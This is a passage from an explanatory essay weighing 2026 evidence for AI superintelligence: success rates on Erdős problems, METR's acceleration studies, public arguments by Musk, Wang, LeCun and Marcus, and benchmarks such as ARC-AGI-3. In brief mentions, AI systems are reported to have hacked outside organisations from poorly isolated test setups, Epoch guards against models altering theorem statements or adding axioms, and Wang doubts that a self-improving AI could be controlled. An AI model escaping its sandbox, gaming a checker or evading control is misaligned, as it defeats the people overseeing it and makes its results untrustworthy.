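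## Measuring how often it happens and what it changes

A system far better than the best researchers should make discoveries regularly, so we need to know how many of its attempts fail for each one that succeeds. We couldn't work out that rate from a single success, even a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. We also need to know what difference the discoveries make, because the minimum test requires useful results.

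### The missing failures

When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many it had tried. Ten successes in 12 attempts would mean the model can solve most of the famous problems people give it, while ten in 1,000 would mean a success rate of 1%.

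Terence Tao raised the same problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. People announce successes but not failures, which leaves what Adamczewski and Bloom call, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, "a numerator without a denominator".

Success rates on open problems have been low where the number of attempts is known. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of attempts on Erdős problems showed models succeeding 1 to 2% of the time in January 2026, mostly on the easier problems. Another team ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then available in Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. In its October release, OpenAI claims about 234 full solutions across roughly 4,000 problems, or about 6%. These problem sets differ in difficulty, so the figures don't show a trend.

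The choice of problems can make a model look better than it is. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, writes that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his site listed them, and that small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. He makes an exception for a few famous problems, including the unit distance problem.

*But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay on the unit distance result, adds that an announcement of this kind needs a control. The essay reports that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already use, to reproduce the disproof. OpenAI's unreleased model may therefore have succeeded because the company searched widely or because the problem was unusually easy for models. In a similar case from August, two older models have since proved one of Astra's ten results, according to thezvi in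 *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

These reruns aren't clean controls either, because the people who ran them knew that a solution existed and which way the answer went.

### Epoch's 68 open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test that removes most of these doubts. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 65 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

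Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. It can run programs and read 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but has no internet access or human help. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks that the model has not altered the statement or added an axiom.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or about 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

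Epoch tracked the budget using an older model's prices because OpenAI had not published Astra's, and the real prices turned out to be about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. But the budget display Astra used to pace its work still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, so Astra might have done slightly better or worse with a correct display.

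Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, although some of that money went on solving the same problems again. Astra's 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other problems all failed.

Problem 1 gives an idea of the standard. Every way of choosing some of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number can be in a set of n numbers with this property. Doubling from 1 makes it 2^(n−1), which is 50% of 2^n, and the best previous construction reduced it to about 22%. Astra proved that it can go below any percentage, however small, if n is large enough. Erdős had thought that there was a fixed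 percentage it could not go below. He called this "perhaps my first serious problem", and it was probably his longest-standing open one.

### Reading a 3% success rate

Astra solved problem 74, which is about colouring infinite networks, in all six of its attempts, and problem 126, which is about prime factors, in all four. If every attempt had the same 3% chance of success, six successes in a row would happen less than once in a billion times. So success depends far more on the problem than on luck. A report on problem 74 alone would accurately give Astra a 100% success rate.

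The zeros for the other four models are weaker evidence. A model that could solve 4% of problems like these would still have about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68. Having to write everything in Lean also lowers the scores. OpenAI's original proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument for one of Epoch's problems and use up its budget while formalising it.

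Few mathematicians would expect to solve any of these problems in three days, so three percent is better than it sounds. But the set is biased against human mathematicians, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. The problems that suited mathematicians well had probably been solved already.

First Proof (2026) has the opposite bias. Its third batch, in October, consisted of ten research problems that already had human solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the answers. Astra alone solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

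The same model can therefore solve 3% of one set of research problems and 70% of another. A success rate means little without a description of the problems, the budget and the harness. To compare models with the best mathematicians, an evaluator would need to give both the same amount of time on problems that neither had tried.

In about two months, from August to 29 October, people and AI systems also solved 17 of Epoch's 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). We can't compare this total with Astra's 2 of 68, because it includes any solution by anyone, at any cost and after any number of failures. But it does mean the August score is a poor guide to what the best systems could do by November.

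### METR's count of discoveries

In August 2026 METR looked at whether the world as a whole was making discoveries faster, rather than at the success rates of particular models. It collected public records from software security, mathematics and optimisation, and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. It counted every advance, whether or not anyone credited AI, which avoids arguments about credit. But a faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

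The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The last column of the table shows the projected total for 2026 divided by the total for 2025.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | Marked as found with AI | Pace against 2025 |
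|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 | about 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 | about 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 | about 2.5 times |

Vulnerabilities credited to AI account for much of the rise in OpenSSL and cURL, but only a small part of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Researchers there may have used AI without saying so. Companies may also have spent more on searches without AI because they feared what attackers could do with it.

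Mathematics probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three entries in 2026, one of them only in part. Recorded solutions to Erdős problems rose as well, but METR had to guess many of the dates and could not explain why solutions had already become more frequent in 2024.

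In August, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Part of the increase could come from researchers being more open about using AI.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to make a program faster or improve a known bound. It tracked seven series of records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best theoretical limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices. Stockfish had improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. AI had contributed a few records in two of the seven series, but none was a large enough improvement to stand out.

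METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data and warned that mistakes probably remain. It could also count only what people had made public.

### What the autumn changed

METR's weak finding on mathematics is out of date. In August it called the Millennium Prize list too sparse to use, because people had solved only one of the seven problems since 2000. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis settled a second, which was also on two of METR's other lists. That proof, together with even a fraction of OpenAI's October results, makes it hard to doubt that mathematical discovery sped up in 2026.

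The finding on optimisation needs a more careful correction. METR had suspected that AI companies were improving their own algorithms without disclosing it. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that AI itself contributed about 80% of the speed-up, again with wide uncertainty.

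Outsiders could easily have missed this acceleration. The released models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds models that Anthropic has not released.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The public records for chess programs and matrix multiplication are still flat, but that is no longer good evidence that AI does little for algorithms in general.

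### Why some fields moved first

Money may explain the differences between fields. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has announced anything similar for chess programs. If money were the whole explanation, though, equal spending should give similar results in every field.

An earlier METR experiment suggests that it does not. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete in public. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%, so they would get about 4% for $10,000. Two other models' apparent gains turned out to be random noise.

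So this work was harder for the models of that time. It may also have been a harder target than old software, because the volunteers had already made training more than 20 times faster and used up the easy improvements, while OpenSSL evidently still had many flaws that nobody had noticed. Also, any new flaw counts, however minor, whereas an optimisation counts only if it beats the best anyone has achieved.

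Tasks vary a lot in difficulty, even within one company. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Secrecy explains some of the rest, because companies have strong reasons to hide better ways of training AI. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with such work, which directly slows publicly recorded progress. But secrecy can't explain the flat line for matrix multiplication, since a mathematician who improved that limit would want everyone to know.

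Poor data could also hide an acceleration in fields where discoveries are hard to count. This is plausible for mathematics but not for Stockfish, because testers play 20,000 games with every new version on the same hardware.

The remaining explanation is how easily results can be checked, which explained earlier why mathematics moved ahead of medicine. It doesn't explain the differences in METR's study, because a computer can also check whether a program is faster, even if it needs repeated runs to rule out noise. Easy checking seems to be necessary for rapid progress but not enough for it. METR could not test this properly, since fields with a simple number to track are nearly always fields where checking is easy. Its comparison leaves out chemistry and biology, where each check needs an experiment.

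### Found but not yet used

A real discovery can still change very little. According to the security company VulnCheck, 45% more new vulnerabilities were reported in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. If there had been 1,000 new vulnerabilities and 20 newly exploited ones before (invented figures), there would be 1,450 and 22 afterwards, and the exploited share would fall from 2% to about 1.5%.

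Part of the reason is that many of the new finds are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities marked as AI finds had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Attackers can also start exploiting a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed.

Still, the number of exploited flaws is an odd measure of usefulness. If a discovery lets a developer fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, the discovery was useful, but the flaw will never appear on a list of exploited vulnerabilities. A better measure would be the number of attacks the fixes prevented, but nobody can observe that directly.

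In mathematics, the delay comes from reading the proofs. Bloom has written short explanations of Astra's five solutions, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until experts can prepare proper papers. After only a superficial look, they think the four proofs of problem 126 contain three different arguments. Poor writing slows the reading further. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its answers.

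A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, because other mathematicians can rely on it. But a new method spreads only once people, or other AI systems, know what it is. Models can write proofs much faster than experts can read them, so the number of unread proofs will probably keep growing unless models also get better at explaining them.

### Why the economy looks much the same

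In the summer of 2026, Noah Smith, who believes superintelligence is already here, asked why life had changed so little. Most people use AI and companies are building enormous data centres, but AI has not greatly disrupted employment, and productivity growth is healthy rather than extraordinary.

The usual reply is that discoveries take time to have effects. The drug that Robin suggested for macular degeneration can't help patients until it has gone through trials, and a faster model doesn't shorten the time patients' eyes take to respond. Companies also have to reorganise their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they gain much from a new tool.

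Simple arithmetic shows how much the slow parts matter. If a share f of a project goes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times faster. With f = 0.1 and k = 10, the result is only about 1.1. Even an infinitely fast model couldn't do better than double the speed of a project in which half the time goes on things it can't help with.

Anthropic may be an example. Its employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet its models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right if AI sped up slightly more than half of the work, because the formula gives 2 when k is 12 and f is about 0.55. A simpler explanation is that the employees overestimated their productivity gains. METR treated their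 answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls.

Some people think the explanation is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Many outcomes depend on chance or on facts nobody has measured, and better reasoning can't make up for either. If this is right, progress in mathematics may be weak evidence of what AI can do in politics or business, where people could already be near the limit of what anyone can predict.

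If lag is the reason, early measures such as the number of drugs entering trials should rise before output does. If returns diminish, better models should bring smaller and smaller gains even where nothing else holds up the work. METR saw no strong diminishing returns in Anthropic's research, but it was not confident about this, and AI may be unusually well suited to AI research compared with other fields.

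For now, the fact that the economy has changed little is only weak evidence against superintelligence. Most of the definitions concern what a system can do, and even the best mathematicians alive have hardly any visible effect on national output. Little economic change is stronger evidence against the claim that the models are far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including running companies and designing products, because someone with access to such a system would have strong reasons to use it. Slow adoption could easily explain a year or two of little change, but that explanation will become less convincing if little has changed after businesses have had many years to adapt.

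## Testing whether success in mathematics carries over to other abilities

In the days after the Riemann announcement, several well-known people in AI argued in public about whether superintelligence had arrived. They agreed on most of the facts, including that a language model had helped prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics and that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. They disagreed about how much we can infer about other abilities from success in mathematics.

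### Musk's announcement

On 21 November, Elon Musk called the proof "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The next day he told the commentator Liv Boeree that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed her to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name a model or give specific evidence.

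The singularity is the point after which technology advances too fast for people to predict or control. Superintelligence is about ability rather than pace, so either could arrive without the other. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people will only recognise a singularity in hindsight. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he explains that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago. This is true in every year, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are.

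Musk's argument from the proof to superintelligence assumes that only a superintelligent system could have done what Claude did. Alpöge says he chose the main ideas himself, so that assumption is hard to support while his messages are private. Musk had also suggested in the summer that the singularity might have begun, citing AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems and hacked into outside organisations. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the hacks showed only that the companies had isolated their test systems badly.

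### Wang's argument from difficulty

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a more careful case on 22 November. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. His reasoning, as Business Today and Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, report it, goes roughly like this:

1. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 began to ace the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The hardest AIME problems take more raw intelligence than the daily work of engineers or business people.
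2. Models still could not do most of that work, because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and the ability to carry out a task on their own.
3. Over the next two years developers supplied much of what was missing, and the models became very good at programming and computer security. So a lack of raw intelligence had not been the obstacle.
4. The Riemann Hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, including AI research.
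5. So raw intelligence is no longer the obstacle in those fields either. The remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

He concluded that AI would probably end up "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also doubted that people could keep control of an AI that improves itself without limits, though he later stressed that this path was not inevitable.

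Wang's conclusion is milder than Musk's. He admits that gaps remain, so by Good's or Bostrom's definition he is describing systems that will become superintelligent once someone fills those gaps.

The third step is his best evidence. Anyone who saw the AIME results as a sign that models would soon be good at programming was right. But programs are unusually easy to check, and the models' progress in programming may have depended on that as much as on the intelligence they had shown in mathematics.

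The last step assumes that problems can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty and that a system which can solve one problem can solve every easier one, which is doubtful even within mathematics. By OpenAI's own count, its model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it was given for the October release. If most of the others are easier than the Riemann Hypothesis, a model can fail at problems far below the top of the scale. If they are harder for a machine, the human ranking doesn't predict which problems are hard for machines, and we can't use it to infer anything about biology or business. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different companies' models and Claude had an expert's help. That help is also a reason not to treat the Riemann proof as a measure of what models can do unaided.

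"Know-how" is also too vague. A good experimental scientist knows which odd readings to ignore and which to follow up, and most people would call that intelligence. If we classify every remaining failure as missing know-how, no failure could count against Wang's claim. He could make it testable by saying in advance what know-how a model needs for a given job. An evaluator could then give the model the same manuals, records and tools that a newly qualified person gets, and see whether it outperforms that person after the same amount of practice.

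Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, added that discovering the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. He may be right about the physics, but the Manhattan Project also needed years of work and enormous factories to enrich uranium and make plutonium. If the intellectual part was as easy as he says, the bomb shows how much of a great achievement can depend on things other than raw intelligence.

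He also has conflicting interests. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure, so it benefits if people expect a lot from AI. But he was praising a competitor, and Meta's best model ranks below several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a widely used index, according to Hindustan Times.

### First results in physics

Theoretical physics is a natural place to look for wider effects because it uses a lot of mathematics but has to agree with experiments. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page paper, produced with GPT-6 Astra, on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Nathaniel Craig used the same model to find a way to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time, which physicists had tried to do for more than 50 years. Inc. Russia reports that physicists are still debating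 Chandrasekaran's theory, and that Craig thinks his method needs more research before anyone can use it.

According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The essay places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science, which is close to pure mathematics on this scale, has also seen a series of major AI results. Physics is closer to the inductive end because several theories can be consistent, and only experiments can show which is correct.

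Frank (2026) notes in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that, for OpenAI's autumn results, people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He calls the results a real achievement, but many scientific questions lack a precise statement or a long record of attempts. A model that depends on either will have less to work with in a young field.

### How well one ability predicts another

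People who are very good at mathematics tend to be above average at other intellectual work, so a theorem is some evidence of a person's wider ability. The strength of this evidence depends on the correlation r between the two abilities. If we measure each ability in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line guess is

second ability = r × first ability.

If mathematics and another ability had a correlation of 0.6, we would expect someone five standard deviations above average in mathematics to be three above average in the other ability, which is outstanding. If the correlation were 0.1, we would expect only half a standard deviation, which is barely noticeable. Both correlations are made up for illustration. Human abilities correlate partly because people share the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing. Language models share neither with us, so we can't assume the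 human correlation applies to them. Nobody has a good estimate of the correlation for machines, and a handful of closely related models could not provide one.

Results from the past year fit both sides, since they show that large gaps between abilities exist but can close quickly, as Wang expects. In March 2026, no frontier model scored above about 0.5% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people find manageable, although Claude Opus 4.6 had solved Donald Knuth's open problem. Mathematical ability was evidently a poor predictor of performance on the games. Six months later, the best model scored over 60% on them under similar conditions.

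Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In March 2025, Daniel Litt joked about a similar mismatch, imagining a person who thought AI would prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple would not have a Siri powered by a language model until 2027. This nearly came true. Apple now has such a Siri, but according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, it runs on Google's model and is not good.

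Uneven ability is direct evidence against any claim that a system is better than people at nearly all intellectual work, whatever causes the weak spots. It is much weaker evidence about what future systems will be able to do. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October that some models already seemed superhuman in specific fields but still struggled with things people find easy. He still thought superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV (2026).

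### LeCun and the self-driving car

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, answered Musk on 22 November, calling this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have level-5 self-driving cars, which can drive without human help in all conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he argued, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training.

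Most people don't consider driving intellectual work, so a superintelligence by Good's definition might be unable to drive. LeCun's argument is stronger on learning, because a system far more intelligent than a teenager should not need a billion hours of practice, 50 million times the teenager's 20.

One user on X replied that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 99,000 hours, which cuts the ratio from 50 million to about 10,000. This is a good correction, but the gap is still very large.

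Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying paying customers. That claim needs evidence from accident records, and a car that works well in selected cities is not a level-5 car. But level 5 is an odd standard for comparing machines with people, since many human drivers would refuse to drive in a blizzard.

The language models that prove theorems are also different systems from the ones that drive cars, so LeCun's test would be fairer if it asked whether a model could design a driving system. A superintelligent engineer with all that data should be able to. Wang could answer that the engineer would still need to build the car and try it on real roads, which is the kind of experimentation he says is missing. He and LeCun would then agree that the car does not exist yet, but disagree about whether more intelligence would produce it.

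LeCun thinks such gaps persist because language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. At Sciences Po in September, he said language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensor data. It raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), so he too has a financial interest in the answer.

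In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world as things that language models lacked. After a year of new theorems, it is very hard to maintain that they can't reason, but their lack of persistent memory and physical understanding is still a reasonable complaint.

### Marcus on the Riemann proof

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) that it does not mean AGI has arrived, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the process. This seems hasty, since AGI is usually supposed to be about as capable as a human, and nearly every human would have needed Alpöge's guidance too. The argument is much stronger against a claim of superintelligence,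 because a system far better than the best mathematicians should not depend on one.

Marcus's main objection is that mathematics has resources other fields lack. Claude could check its steps with Lean and build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had spent years writing. Medicine and robotics have no equivalent. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right.

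But a model does not always need Lean to find a proof. The unit distance disproof and Claude's August theorem were ordinary written arguments before anyone put them into Lean. Lean may have mattered more during training, when developers could use it to reward correct proofs. If so, a trained model might keep some of the benefit on problems that Lean can't check, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

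In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's new system could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no wider value. He complained that OpenAI had not described the procedure, the architecture or the failure rate. His response was fair, and it applies equally to the Riemann proof.

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. The comparison is good in one respect, because success at a famous intellectual task again made people expect too much. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for programming and many other jobs. Some of his details also went out of date within days. He took the joke about 250,000 pages literally, and he wrote before anyone had published a readable outline of the argument.

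Marcus and Miles Brundage, who runs an institute for verifying AI systems, have proposed their own test, in which an AI would have to do ten tasks at least as well as the best human experts. According to Live Science, these include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. They meant it as a test for AGI, but matching the best experts at such different tasks is closer to superintelligence. The test covers many more abilities than theorem proving, but some of the results would be hard to grade. A reader can check in minutes whether a legal case exists, but judges may never agree on whether a screenplay is Oscar-calibre.

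### Learning lastingly from experience

Nick Bostrom has said that for language models it is "always their first day at the job". A new employee asks basic questions for a week and needs much less help after a year. A deployed model normally doesn't learn this way, as Gwern also complained, so it can repeat a mistake it made the day before.

This is a reasonable minimum test because expertise in most professions, including research, comes from experience. A scientist who has spent a decade on one problem remembers hundreds of failed approaches and has a sense of why they failed.

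Without a harness, a model fails this test by design. The best objection is that nobody needs to use it that way, because a harness can save notes and give them to the model the next day. Claude's subagents built on one another's findings in the summer without further training. If the notes are good enough, it may not matter where the system stores what it has learned. A company could also copy one agent's notes to a million others, whereas a human expert has to train each successor separately.

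However, summaries leave out details that may matter later, and notes convey facts better than skills such as playing the piano.

An evaluator could measure how well a model learns from experience by giving it and some new employees the same hundred jobs at a real company, one after another, then comparing how much each improves from the first ten jobs to the last ten. A model could easily do better than the employees at first and worse by the end. No such comparison with a current frontier model seems to have been published, so we don't know how far a model's notes can replace lasting learning.

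### Coping with unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures whether a system can learn something new within a single task. The system plays small puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out how to win by trying things and noticing what happens. People can solve all the games. The test is based on the idea that a generally intelligent system should be able to handle a situation nobody has prepared it for.

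When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. By 24 July the top score had reached 30.2%, which Live Science cited as a sign of how far models still had to go. On 3 September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra, OpenAI's new model, scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

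Both scores come from the same model on the same day, so progress over time does not explain the difference. The foundation compares models using the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. A long game produces more observations than a model can hold at once. If the harness discards the wrong ones, the model presumably loses rules it has already worked out. On this reading, most of Astra's failures with the Standard harness came from limited memory rather than poor reasoning.

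OpenAI says Astra saturates the test. That claim is fair if we are judging the whole system, because customers also use the model with a harness. A person solving a long puzzle would be allowed to take notes too. The lower score is better for comparing models and judging how much Astra can do without special help from its makers.

OpenAI may have built the memory features for general use or with games like these in mind. General features are part of the system's ability, but features that suit one test particularly well may not help on another. The foundation could find out which these are by inventing a different kind of environment and running Astra on it with the same adapter.

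Even a 99.9% score with no caveats would be limited evidence of general ability. The games are small and follow fixed rules, and a player can retry a move without penalty. A person starting work in an unfamiliar country faces vague goals, incomplete information and mistakes that can't be undone. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Reliability on long tasks

A system far better than experts should be able to finish long jobs without losing track of what it is doing. METR measures this with a time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon may take much less than 16 hours to finish such a task, or more.

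The 50% horizon has grown very fast. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reported a horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in November 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long.

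Half the time is a low standard for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. A simplified version of its curve shows how the two are related. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is about

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and an invented k of 1, the chance reaches 80% when t/h is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is four hours. It reaches 99% only when t/h is 1/99, or about ten minutes. The same model can therefore look like a colleague who handles two days of work or like one who needs watching after ten minutes. The right description depends on how costly a mistake would be.

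The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon is also growing quickly, doubling about every 4.2 months. If that continued, a four-hour horizon would grow to about 29 hours in a year.

Repeated attempts help when someone can check the results. A model that proves a theorem half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and the proof checker Lean can identify a correct proof. Legal disputes and medical diagnoses may have no equivalent check, so a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. This is another reason to expect success in mathematics to carry over unevenly to other abilities.

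The best objection to using time horizons as a minimum test is that METR's tasks are mostly technical and have clear scoring rules, so success on them could overstate how well a model would work in an ordinary office. Human experts also fail at some long tasks, so we would need to know their success rate before saying a model is worse. METR doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for Astra, and one would probably be too long for the current tasks to measure.

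### Abstraction and prediction

SuperARC is one of the few tests presented as a direct measure of superintelligence. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues introduced it in April 2025. It is based on the idea that understanding a pattern means being able to compress it. For example, the digits 01 repeated 500 times make a sequence of 1,000 digits, which can be shortened to the instruction "write 01 five hundred times". Someone who has not noticed the pattern has to write out all 1,000 digits.

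Compression and prediction are closely related. If a predictor gives probability p to the digit that comes next, a good code needs about −log₂ p bits to record that digit. With p = 0.5 for every digit, 1,000 digits take 1,000 bits, and with p = 0.99 they take about 15. Better predictions therefore allow shorter descriptions, and a short description of the data so far usually gives good predictions.

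According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), Zenil's team tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta families. The models generally did no better than "print" programs, which repeat a whole sequence without finding a rule. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team concluded that the models were still far from AGI or superintelligence.

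These results are over a year and a half old, and in that time the best models went from solving competition problems to proving research theorems. No SuperARC result seems to be available for a frontier model of late 2026, so we can't conclude much about present systems from this test.

SuperARC also has problems that newer models would not solve. For a short sequence, the print program may be the shortest, so a model that gives it can be right. For a longer sequence, the ideal answer depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so the scoring has to use approximations, as with the Legg-Hutter score. Zenil's team favours a hybrid approach based on its own compression method, and he founded a company that applies superintelligence to healthcare, so a result from another team would be more convincing. SuperARC also deliberately avoids using people as the standard, which makes it hard to use with any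 definition that requires a superintelligent system to outperform people.

### Posing new questions and concepts

In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that developers were producing excellent students rather than great scientists. The models answered difficult questions that already had answers. Great scientists, in his view, ask questions nobody else has thought of and doubt what everyone around them believes.

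The 2026 results settle only part of this. Models now solve problems that had no known answers, but people posed nearly all of them, and Claude's August theorem is still the best exception. Models have also contradicted accepted beliefs in a limited sense, as in the unit distance disproof, where the model was working on a problem whose two possible answers were already clear.

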